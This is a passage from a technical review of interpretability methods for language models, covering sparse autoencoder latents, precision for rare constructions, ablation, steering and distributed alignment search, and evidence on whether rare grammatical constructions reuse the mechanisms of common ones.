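The clearest practical gain came from specialized SAEs without tilting. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They then removed latents related to gender and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy on the worst combination was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with a specialized one. This advantage almost disappeared when they also retrained the classifier, which raised accuracy to 89.0% with the general SAE and 89.5% with the specialized one.

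The method would need a different kind of search to find grammatical constructions. Given "a beautiful five days in Texas", a search by meaning would probably return more text about holidays, not more AANNs. A search for shared words would work for "let alone" but not for a pattern with open slots. A search for sequences of word classes, such as article, adjective, numeral and plural noun, would be more suitable.

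### A rare concept with no latent of its own

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for known concepts in SAEs trained on image models. One of their datasets contains bird photographs that people had labelled for 312 attributes, such as wing colour. For each attribute, the researchers selected up to three latents that together best matched the labels.

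The match failed for purple underparts. None of the four images that most strongly activated the selected latents showed a bird with that attribute. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to rarity, since very few photographs in the dataset show purple underparts.

This is a single example, and the researchers did not test their explanation by adding more purple birds. The SAE also had only 256 latents, fewer than the number of attributes, so many attributes could not have had their own latent. Across all the attributes, probes trained directly on the image model's activations matched the labels much better than the SAE latents did. Failing to find a latent for a concept, or for a construction such as AANN, is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

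### Latents that reappear after retraining

Even if a search finds a good candidate, another SAE trained on the same model might not contain it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested how this depends on the amount of training data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

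The comparison paired every latent with one in the reference SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent had a consistent partner if both pairings matched it to the same reference latent. It counted as reproduced if its encoder and decoder directions also each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the partner's, where 1 means identical. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a type of SAE that keeps only the largest latent values in each batch of tokens.

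| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Consistent partner | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A latent's consistent partner in another SAE can still have a different meaning. In one pair with medium similarity, the latent in the SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. One of the closest matches was a grammatical latent for comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than". But comparatives are common, and Ghosh and colleagues don't break down their main results by how often a latent is active.

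Rare latents may be less stable across training runs. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the latents that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction. A latent for a rare construction also contributes little on average, so it may be one of the unstable ones. A direct test would train several SAEs from different random starting points and check whether each contains a latent that passes the same tests for the AANN.

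That check is still needed when an SAE reconstructs activations well. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, although most of their latents were not reproduced. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created artificial activations from known features, so that the learned directions can be compared with the true ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several types of SAE on this benchmark. One accounted for 84% of the variation in the activations, but the average similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was only 0.38.

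### Precision in running text

Two numbers describe how well a latent detects a construction. Recall is the share of true instances on which the latent is active, and precision is the share of its activations that are true instances. Precision depends on how common the construction is. If a fraction $\pi$ of sentences contain it, and the latent has recall $r$ and is active on a fraction $f$ of the other sentences (false alarms), then

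$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a construction occurs in 1 of every 100,000 sentences, and a latent detects it with 99% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In ten million sentences, the latent is active on 99 of the 100 that contain the construction and on about 10,000 that don't, so its precision is about 1%. On a test set where half the sentences contain the construction, the same latent has a precision of 99.9%.

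The next table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to constructions of different frequencies. The three real frequencies come from the counts in the English Web Treebank and assume that each instance occurs in a separate sentence.

| Material | One instance in every | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 2 sentences | 99.9% |
| Restrictive relative clauses | 33 sentences | 97% |
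| Noun-preposition-noun | 792 sentences | 56% |
| Topicalization | 2,770 sentences | 26% |
| Invented rare construction | 100,000 sentences | 1% |

For the rarest construction, 90% precision would require at most about one false alarm per 900,000 sentences. Small test sets can't establish a rate that low. A latent with a 6% false-alarm rate still has almost a 5% chance of not firing on any of 50 negative sentences, the number that Jing and colleagues had for each phenomenon. Probes have the same problem, and selectivity scores don't solve it because they measure whether a probe can memorize arbitrary labels.

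A latent with low precision can still be useful. In the example, a sentence that activates the latent is about 1,000 times more likely to contain the construction than a random sentence, so the latent could help researchers find instances. It could also be one of several cues that the model combines. But calling it an AANN latent would be misleading, because 99% of the sentences that activate it don't contain the construction.

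### Top examples and weak activations

Researchers often interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, which can hide nearly all the false alarms. The 10,099 activations above might be distributed like this (the numbers are invented):

| Strength of activation | Sentences | True instances | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |
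| Weak | 8,999 | 4 | 0.04% |

The ten examples with the strongest activations could easily all be AANNs. A sample from the whole range of activations would show that the description fits only the strong ones. It would also suggest counting only strong activations, which raises precision from 1% to 80% but lowers recall from 99% to 80%. Researchers should choose the threshold for a strong activation on one set of sentences and test it on another.

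Automated evaluations differ in how they choose test examples. Muhamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each latent from its ten strongest examples, then predict which of ten other examples would activate it. The test was balanced, with five examples that activated the latent and five that didn't. Karvonen and colleagues draw examples from different activation strengths and add random texts as controls. This is better for judging descriptions, but random texts are easy to reject when the construction is rare, because few of them contain anything similar.

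Hard distractors are therefore also necessary. Klotz and colleagues matched a latent to the label "sports ball", but its four strongest images were all related to tennis, and only two clearly showed a ball. Testing it on images of tennis courts without balls, rather than random photographs of kitchens, would have revealed the mistake. For the AANN, the equivalent distractor is a phrase such as "a beautiful five-bedroom house". A set full of distractors doesn't reflect ordinary text, so its false-alarm rate should be reported separately from precision in running text.

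With few examples, a latent may also appear to track a construction by chance, because an SAE has so many latents. If 65,536 latents took random values on ten sentence pairs, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being higher on the correct sentence in every pair, so about 64 would pass by luck. Real latents are often inactive on both sentences, which lowers the number, but Klotz and colleagues found that even an untrained SAE matched concepts better as its dictionary grew. To correct for this, they subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. Testing the selected latent on new sentences is another safeguard.

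### Corpora for measuring recall

Measuring recall requires a set of true instances that researchers found without using the latent. Otherwise, the count leaves out the instances that the latent misses. Absorption makes this especially important, because a latent that fails to fire on "a mere five days" might still have excellent precision.

If recall is low, other latents may detect the missing instances. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a small group of latents. They start with one that has few false alarms, then repeatedly add the one that best covers the remaining instances, and stop when the overall match no longer improves. Groups matched the labels better than single latents for every type of SAE they tested. However, a group of narrow latents could detect all AANNs without any of them representing what AANNs have in common.

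To collect 500 examples of a construction that occurs in 1 of 100,000 sentences, annotators would have to read about 50 million sentences of random text. A practical alternative is to search broadly for the construction's form and then sort the results. Rozner and colleagues used a language model to do this sorting for the "much less" construction.

People still need to check what a model accepts and some of what it rejects. Suppose 100 of 765 strings are true instances, roughly the proportion for "much less", and a model accepts 95% of the true instances and 5% of the others. It would accept 95 true instances and 33 false ones, for a precision of 74%. The five missing instances would be among the 637 rejected strings. If they all have an unusual form, a corpus of only accepted strings would make every latent look better than it is.

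The initial search can introduce a similar bias. A pattern that requires a number spelled out as a word would miss "an astonishing 200 pages", and the results would not show the omission. Searching in several ways and comparing the results can reveal such gaps.

Human labels also contain errors. Klotz and colleagues found an image that clearly showed a striped breast but was labelled wrongly. In another case, the mismatch came from the latent. It was matched to orange upperparts, but three of its four strongest images lacked that label because the latent responded to orange on the birds' underparts. Labelling errors matter more for rare constructions. If annotators wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 ordinary sentences as containing a construction that occurs in 1 of 100,000, about 99% of the positive labels will be false, so a second annotator should check every positive case.

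Very small collections can't measure recall well even with perfect labels. The English Web Treebank has six topicalized sentences, and a latent with a true recall of only 60% would detect all six about 5% of the time.

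## How do researchers test whether the model uses a feature?

Researchers change the part of an activation that seems to carry a feature, then check whether the model's predictions change in the expected way. The crudest tests remove a unit, and the most precise ones replace a single number with its value from another sentence. The precise tests usually depend on a learned direction, so the intervention may create the effect it is supposed to detect.

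### Latents that respond but have no effect

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained tiny two-layer transformers on artificial languages whose rules they wrote, so they knew which properties a model might need to represent. They found latents that respond to exactly the right property but have no influence on the output.

One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, such as "+ 3 4" for 3 + 4. Every operator takes a fixed number of operands, so an unfinished sequence always needs a specific number of expressions to complete it. An SAE trained on the first layer's output had a latent that was active only when exactly one expression was missing. If the model used this latent to determine when to stop, forcing it to a high value should make the model stop after one more expression. Menon and colleagues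 set the latent to its maximum, to zero and to the negative of its maximum on four sequences that lacked 4, 1, 2 and 8 expressions. At every setting, the model produced exactly the number of expressions each sequence lacked.

Another language was a simple fragment of English. Its SAE had a latent that was active only on adjectives, wherever they occurred. Setting this latent to values across its whole range did not visibly change the share of adjectives or any other word class in the output, or how many sentences were grammatical.

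The arithmetic model almost always produced valid expressions, so it must keep count. The latent could be a by-product of the count, or the model could have other copies of that information. The way SAEs learn may also be part of the problem. When the researchers added a training term that rewarded effects on the output, the SAE often learned latents that did influence the model. These models are far smaller than models of real English.

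### Ablating activations

Ablation replaces the activations of some neurons, latents or larger components with an uninformative value, usually zero or an average. An average is generally safer, because a component's activations may never be zero in normal use.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, turn the effect of an ablation into a percentage. They use pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" (followed by "is") and "The keys to the cabinet" (followed by "are"). The agreement gap $G_b$ is the average log ratio between the probabilities of the correct and the incorrect verb. The necessity of a component is the share of the gap that disappears when its activations are replaced by their average:

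$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_b}$$

In one of their tests, the gap fell from 3.48 to 0.76, so the necessity was $(3.48 - 0.76)/3.48 = 0.78$, or 78%.

A large effect can mean only that the ablation damaged the model. Yao and colleagues found that replacing the output of the first feed-forward network at the subject with its average made the correct verb much harder to predict, while doing the same five layers later made almost no difference. The first network may construct the information about number, or later layers may need its normal output to work. Hardy and Padó guarded against this kind of damage by requiring that grammatical sentences keep their probability.

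Ablation can also miss components that the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component fails. Ablating a component that has a backup may therefore have little effect, even though the model normally relies on that component.

### Steering along a direction

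Steering adds a multiple of a direction $a$ to the activation $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha a$$

With $h = (1, 2)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 5$, adding $\alpha a$ to $h$ gives the new activation $(6, 2)$. If $a$ represents plural number, the model should now assign plural verbs a higher probability than singular ones. Jing and colleagues ran this kind of test when they amplified latents.

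As with that amplification, success doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction. One reason is that the researcher chooses the strength. If values along $a$ normally lie between 0 and 3, then 6 is higher than anything the model has encountered, and the later layers might react to it in a way they never otherwise do. Researchers do use values outside the normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

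### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention avoids this choice by taking the new value from another sentence. The researcher runs the model on a source sentence ("The keys to the cabinet") and stores a component's activation. They then run the model on a base sentence ("The key to the cabinet"), replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the component carries information about grammatical number that the rest of the model uses.

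Yao and colleagues call the strength of this effect sufficiency:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

$G_s$ is the gap on the source sentence, measured with the same two verbs in the same order, so it is negative if the model gets the source right. A sufficiency of 100% means that swapping the component has the same effect as changing the sentence. In the test above, the gap was 3.48 on the base sentences, −3.48 on the source sentences and −2.29 after the swap, so the sufficiency was $5.77/6.96$, or 83%.

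Both sentences in these pairs are grammatical, unlike in BLiMP, where only one sentence in each pair is. A general direction for grammaticality, such as the one Li and Kim found, can't explain the result, since it would have about the same value for both sentences.

But swapping a whole component transfers everything that differs between the two sentences. To test whether a single direction represents the feature, researchers must swap only the part of the activation along that direction and keep the rest unchanged.

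### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction or subspace on which an interchange intervention has the predicted effect. In the one-dimensional version, $b$ is the activation on the base sentence, $s$ is the activation on the source sentence, and $a$ is a direction of length 1. The new activation is

$$b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

The formula gives the base activation the source's value along $a$ and changes nothing at right angles to it. With $b = (1, 2)$, $s = (3, 0)$ and $a = (1, 0)$, the dot products are 3 and 1, and the result is

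$$(1, 2) + (3 - 1)(1, 0) = (3, 2)$$

If $a$ were $(0, 1)$ instead, the result would be $(1, 0)$, so everything depends on the choice of direction.

DAS starts with a random direction. It performs the intervention on a training pair and records the probability that the model gives to the source sentence's answer, which is "are" in the example. It then calculates how a small change to $a$ would raise that probability, adjusts $a$ accordingly, and repeats the process on hundreds of pairs. If $y_s$ is the source's answer, the training minimizes

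$$-\sum \log p_a(y_s \mid b, s)$$

where $p_a$ is the model's probability after the intervention along $a$. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS adjusts only the 2,048 numbers in $a$ for a given layer and position. Researchers then test the finished direction on new pairs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They found perfect alignments for two relations, equality between items and entailment between words ("puppy" entails "dog"). However, the representation of entailment broke down into representations of the individual words, while the representation of equality did not. A subspace that seems to control a whole construction could likewise consist of information about particular words.

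### Measuring the effect

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, introduced the measure that later DAS studies of grammar have used. It compares the odds of the two answers before and after the intervention:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \times \frac{p_a(y_s \mid b, s)}{p_a(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

Here $y_b$ is the base sentence's answer. Suppose the base answer has probability 0.8 and the other answer 0.1 before the intervention, and 0.2 and 0.6 afterwards. The first ratio is 8, the second is 3, and the measure is $\ln 24$, or about 3.2. If the intervention doesn't change the odds, the measure is 0.

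A high value doesn't guarantee that the answer changes. If the intervention changes the probabilities of the base answer and the alternative from 0.98 and 0.001 to 0.6 and 0.3, the measure is $\ln 490$, or about 6.2, but the base answer is still more likely. The measure also leaves out all other words. Probabilities of 0.002 and 0.006 after the intervention would give the same 3.2 as 0.2 and 0.6, even though the model would almost always continue with something else.

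### How DAS compared with other methods

*CausalGym* contains 29 English tasks, including agreement, words such as "any" that need a negation, and filler-gap dependencies. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts used it to compare seven ways of finding a direction in Pythia models of different sizes. One used the weights of a linear probe as the direction. Another, difference-in-means, subtracted one average activation from another, as Li and Kim's probe does. The researchers trained on 400 examples per task, tested on 100 others, and averaged the best result from each layer.

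They also adapted the control task that Hewitt and Liang proposed for probes. For example, in a task where the model should continue with "he" or "she", they replaced those answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". Selectivity is still the result on the real task minus the result on the control task, but each result now measures an effect on the model's output.

| Model size | DAS effect | Probe effect | Difference-in-means effect | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Difference-in-means selectivity |
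|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS had by far the largest effects, but in the three larger models in the table it was less selective than the probe. Only DAS uses the model's output during training, and it optimizes nearly what the test measures. Much of its advantage is therefore weak evidence about the model's grammar.

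A probe's direction often influences the model's output, even though the probe never receives any information about that output. An effect of 3.66 multiplies the odds by about 39, while random directions had effects of at most 0.05. These results are more encouraging than the weak link between probe scores and minimal pairs would suggest.

The same study traced how information about negation moves through the model. After "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", a model can continue with "any", but after "The athlete that loved…", "some" should be more likely. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the information had its strongest effects first at "that", then at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in later ones. Earlier in training, it went more directly from the first word to the end, and the intermediate steps appeared later. DAS also showed effects in a model with random weights,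 which has learned no grammar, so its results need support from other methods. In this case, the probe identified largely the same positions as important.

### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Yao and colleagues came much closer to a complete causal account of one grammatical pattern. They traced how the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The guard near the doctors". A circuit for this task has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information past "doctors" and use it to choose the verb.

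To find candidate neurons, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the agreement gap, which estimates how much the gap would change if the neuron changed slightly:

$$\text{score}_n = v_n \frac{\partial G}{\partial v_n}$$

This is only an approximation, so they tested the candidates with ablations and interchange interventions. They added a few neurons that they had identified by other means and removed those that made little difference. The final circuit has three stages:

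- **Detection.** Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, are highly active on plural nouns. On singular nouns they are about as active as on words that aren't nouns at all.
- **Transport.** One attention head in layer 13 carries the information to the last word before the verb. An attention head is one of several units within a layer that move information between tokens.
- **Choice of verb.** Eight neurons at that last word, in layers 14 and 15, affect the probabilities of the verbs. Some favour the correct form and others seem to oppose it.

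The 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency in the examples above are for the circuit alone. Including all the feed-forward neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raises them only to 83% and 88%.

The researchers then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to search for a single direction within the head's 256-dimensional output. Ablating only this direction removed 71% of the agreement gap, and swapping it had 71% of the effect of changing the sentence. For the whole head, the figures were 67% and 68%. The remaining 255 dimensions had slightly negative scores, so the head seems to affect agreement through this one direction.

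The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and 80 sentences from Wikipedia. Its necessity was between 67% and 86% across these three sets. It still worked with most new subjects and verbs, but failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The eight neurons that determine the verb may therefore depend partly on the kind of word the model is processing.

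Agreement behaviour hardly changed after the first 2% of training, but the mechanism changed. The table shows how many neurons at the subject the researchers needed to reach at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. It also shows the most important attention head, with the lower of its two scores.

| Training step | Neurons at the subject | Leading head | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 | 49% |
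| 5,000 | 83 | layer 15, head 7 | 51% |
| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 | 43% |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 | 55% |
| 143,000 (end) | 31 | layer 13, head 7 | 67% |

These neuron counts are estimates. They exceed the ten in the final circuit because here the subject neurons must produce the effect without the other two stages. The number of subject neurons also usually fell during ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, and the leading head changed in six of them. Different components can therefore produce the same grammatical behaviour, both in different models and in one model at different stages of training.

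Yao and colleagues consider the circuit incomplete. A second head in layer 15 and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number, and the circuit leaves out the first feed-forward network. They relied on manual choices that might not work for other patterns. Agreement depends on a simple contrast between singular and plural. An equally detailed account of the AANN, however, would have to show where the model combines the article, adjective and numeral, and how the combination affects the noun.

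### Can an intervention create its own effect?

Makelov and colleagues describe an "interpretability illusion", in which a learned direction controls the output even though the model doesn't normally use it. DAS can find such a direction by combining two unrelated ones. The first differs between the two sentences but doesn't affect later layers. The second can change the output but is dormant, meaning that its value is the same on both sentences.

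Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0, although a positive value would make the model choose a plural verb. The source activation is then $s = (1, 0)$ and the base is $b = (-1, 0)$. If DAS learns the diagonal direction $a = (0.71, 0.71)$, the dot products are 0.71 and −0.71, and the new activation is

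$$(-1, 0) + 1.42 \times (0.71, 0.71) \approx (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 in both sentences, so the model switches to a plural verb. Swapping either coordinate alone would not have changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. DAS found an effective direction in a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. The hidden values of these layers are especially vulnerable because the rest of the model can't use many of their dimensions. In the Pythia model above, each feed-forward network reduces 8,192 hidden values to 2,048, which leaves at least 6,144 such dimensions. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. They also found a direction for the same task that further tests confirmed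 is part of the mechanism. The DAS studies of grammar described here mostly work in the residual stream.

Researchers can also swap the whole activation as a check. In the example, this replaces $(-1, 0)$ with $(1, 0)$, and the output stays the same because later layers don't use the first coordinate. An effect is suspicious if it appears when one direction is swapped but disappears when the whole component is. The agreement circuit passes this check, since swapping the whole attention head has almost as large an effect as swapping the single direction.

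A more general objection is that the result depends on how flexible the learned mapping is allowed to be. DAS looks for a linear direction or subspace, but a model might encode a feature non-linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the linear mapping with a neural network and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any model can then be matched to any algorithm. If every input has its own activation, and some activation leads to each possible output, a sufficiently flexible mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. They confirmed this on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task with two names. Interventions still produced the predicted answer 100% of the time.

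Sutter and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise if the mapping has to be linear. The general proof therefore doesn't apply to one-dimensional DAS, but using this method means assuming that the model encodes the feature linearly. Even then, not every linear result is trustworthy, since *CausalGym* reports effects in untrained models.

Interventions can also produce activations that no real sentence would produce. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a disc of natural activations. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred at $(0, 0)$, the points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They also found that DAS, SAE reconstructions and patching along an average difference all moved activations in real models away from their natural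 distribution.

How much the shift away from natural activations matters depends on the claim. It is harmless to a claim about the output if later layers ignore it, or if they respond only to a value's sign and that sign is right. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary sentences never use, as in the interpretability illusion. Grant and colleagues added a training term that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the shift without making the interventions less accurate. They present it as a first step and don't claim that earlier results are wrong.

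### Controls for learned directions

As a control, *CausalGym* trains a new direction on random answers to measure how flexible DAS is. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a direction on the real answers and tests it on random ones, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car". A direction specific to agreement should have little effect on the choice between those words.

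Researchers studied agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap dependencies in 15 languages and four models. Directions trained in one language had significantly larger effects on the same phenomenon in other languages than on random answers or on the other two phenomena. For agreement and filler-gap dependencies, the researchers also replaced the usual answers with new grammatical ones, a test that a direction would fail if it only made "are" more probable. The directions generally still worked.

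Unrelated tasks are most informative when they share surface properties with the real one. In the English study of filler-gap constructions, Boguraev and colleagues (2025) used two such controls. They chose subject-verb agreement because the distance between the related words is similar. The other control was a choice between verbs with and without an object. The model should predict a full stop after "ran" and "him" after "liked", the same two continuations as in many of the filler-gap sentences, so a direction that only favoured full stops would affect this control too. The learned directions affected both controls much less than they affected filler-gap constructions that were absent from their training.

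These controls are good at exposing directions that promote particular words, but they can miss the interpretability illusion. In the two-coordinate example, the diagonal direction would work for any new noun, because the ignored coordinate still separates singular from plural. It would also work for new verbs and have no effect on a task that doesn't involve number. Only a test of the whole component, or of how later layers use each part of the direction, would reveal the problem.

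## Do rare constructions rely on the mechanisms of common ones?

Some rare constructions rely at least partly on the mechanisms of common ones. Small models learn a good deal about "a beautiful five days" from more common phrases such as "a few days", and models use some of the same components for rare and common filler-gap constructions. The evidence is weaker that these shared mechanisms come from the common constructions. That claim rests on seven constructions, and later studies only partly agree with it.

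Rare constructions could rely on common ones during learning, if a model learns about a rare construction from common patterns in its training text, or during processing, if the finished model uses the same components for both. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other, because a model could learn the AANN with the help of phrases like "a few days" and still end up with separate neurons for it. Researchers study learning by removing sentences from the training text, and processing by changing the model's activations.

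### Training without the AANN

Misra and Mahowald trained small transformers, with 97 million parameters, on different versions of BabyLM. For one version, they removed all 2,448 AANNs they found and repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same. They trained three models on each version and averaged the results.

They tested the models on 2,027 AANNs that did not occur in the training text and that people had rated above 7 out of 10. On the earlier test, which compares each AANN with four corrupted versions and where chance is 6.25%, models trained on the full text scored about 70% and models trained without AANNs scored 47%. Direct examples help, but nearly two thirds of the models' advantage over guessing remains without them. Simple models that predict each word from the previous three scored 0%, so short word sequences can't explain the result.

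Misra and Mahowald also checked whether models would learn any word order equally well. They replaced the AANNs in the training text with an order that English doesn't have, as in "ninety whopping a pages". The resulting models scored 37% on the invented order and about 43% on AANNs, although they had seen thousands of examples of the invented order and no AANNs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the invented order, because one of the alternatives it was scored against, "ninety whopping pages", is ordinary English, whereas all the alternatives to the AANN are ungrammatical.

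The search for AANNs could have missed some, although it found 17 of the 18 in a final hand-checked sample. To estimate the effect of any missed AANNs, the researchers trained models on text with only 300 examples of an invented word order. These examples barely improved the models' scores on that order, so a few hundred missed AANNs probably don't explain the 47%.

Models trained without AANNs still followed the restrictions on adjectives. Like people, they gave lower scores to phrases such as "a blue five pencils" than to phrases with "mere" or "beautiful".

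### Removing the relatives

If models learn the AANN from related patterns, also removing those patterns from the training data should make AANNs less probable. Misra and Mahowald tested several candidates. "A few days" combines "a" with a plural noun, as the AANN does, and "six months is a long time" treats a plural amount as a single unit. A more superficial cue is that "a" comes before an adjective 14.6 times as often as before a numeral in BabyLM, which could by itself favour "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days".

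They measured the effect by averaging SLOR, the frequency-corrected score described earlier, over well-formed AANNs. The last column compares each version with the one that lacks only AANNs.

| Also removed from the training text | Instances | Effect on AANN scores |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple", "a dozen" and similar, with a plural noun | 55,373 | Large drop |
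| The same phrases, plus plural amounts with singular verbs | 62,744 | Large drop |
| "A" plus adjective, until it is as common as "a" plus numeral | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random text without any of these patterns | As much as in the largest removal | Little change |

Misra and Mahowald quantify only one of these effects. Removing the measure phrases that models could treat as singular made unseen AANNs 36.5% less likely on average. The random removal shows that losing a large amount of text is not enough to cause such a drop.

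Most of the removals had little effect on the four-word models. Changing the balance of adjectives and numerals had a larger effect, which may therefore come partly from local word sequences. The effect of "a few days" seems to require something more abstract. But the researchers scored only the well-formed phrases in this experiment, so a lower score doesn't show that the models stopped preferring them to the corrupted versions.

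When the AANNs stayed in the training text, removing related constructions mattered much less, although removing the measure phrases still lowered the scores. The researchers also divided the AANNs into two halves of 1,224, one with repetitive wording (such as "great many things", which occurs 42 times in BabyLM) and one with varied wording (such as "impressive 30 appearances", which occurs once). Models trained on the varied half generally gave higher scores to new AANNs, though variety in the numerals made little difference. A count of instances can therefore overstate how much evidence a model has for a general pattern.

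Small models also learn the form of "let alone" without direct evidence of it in their training data, as they do with the AANN. These results don't show whether the trained models use the same components for a rare construction and its more common relatives.

### One direction for seven constructions

Boguraev and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven filler-gap constructions share processing. They paired each sentence with one that has no gap, and the two differ in the next word. The counts come from the English Web Treebank.

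| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** | 308, with the next row |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** | |
| Direct question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** | 82 |
| Restrictive relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** | 504 |
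| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** | 20 |
| Pseudocleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** | 6 |

They used DAS to learn a direction from six of the constructions and tested it on the seventh. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, swapping the value along this direction affected the held-out construction significantly more than it affected the two controls described earlier, agreement and verb type. This was true at every position in one-clause sentences, and models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results.

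In the regression that Boguraev and colleagues report, the direction's effect depended more on matching animacy, that is, training and testing on fillers of the same kind ("who" or "what"), than on including a construction in the training set. At the verb, the average effect was about 9 on the log-odds measure. Matching animacy added about 4.3, which multiplies the odds by roughly 70, while including a construction added only about 0.5, which was not statistically significant. At the filler, matching animacy added 2.2 and including a construction added 1.3, and both were significant.

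Standard accounts of these constructions give animacy no important role. The direction therefore generalizes well across sentence patterns but less well across words. The weaker generalization across words may come partly from the answers, because changing "who" to "what" in the templates usually also changes "him" to "it".

A direction learned from one-clause sentences also lost most of its effect in the middle of longer sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", then regained some of it by the final verb. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that nothing up to the first verb shows that a second clause is coming, so the model initially processes the sentence like a shorter one.

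### Sources and receivers

To find out whether common constructions help with rare ones, Boguraev and colleagues trained a direction on one construction at a time and tested it on all seven. They treated the results as a network, with an arrow from one construction to another if the transfer exceeded a threshold. A construction with many outgoing arrows is a source, and one with many incoming arrows is a receiver.

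Suppose a direction learned from direct questions keeps 90% of its original effect when applied to pseudoclefts, 60% for clefts and 20% for topicalization (invented numbers). Direct questions then have three outgoing arrows at a threshold of 10%, two at 50% and one at 80%. Because any single threshold is arbitrary, the researchers repeated the count over a range of thresholds and combined the results into one score.

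Transfer tended to be greater to rarer constructions and slightly greater from common ones. Boguraev and colleagues propose that the model encounters common constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, then uses these mechanisms for similar but rarer constructions.

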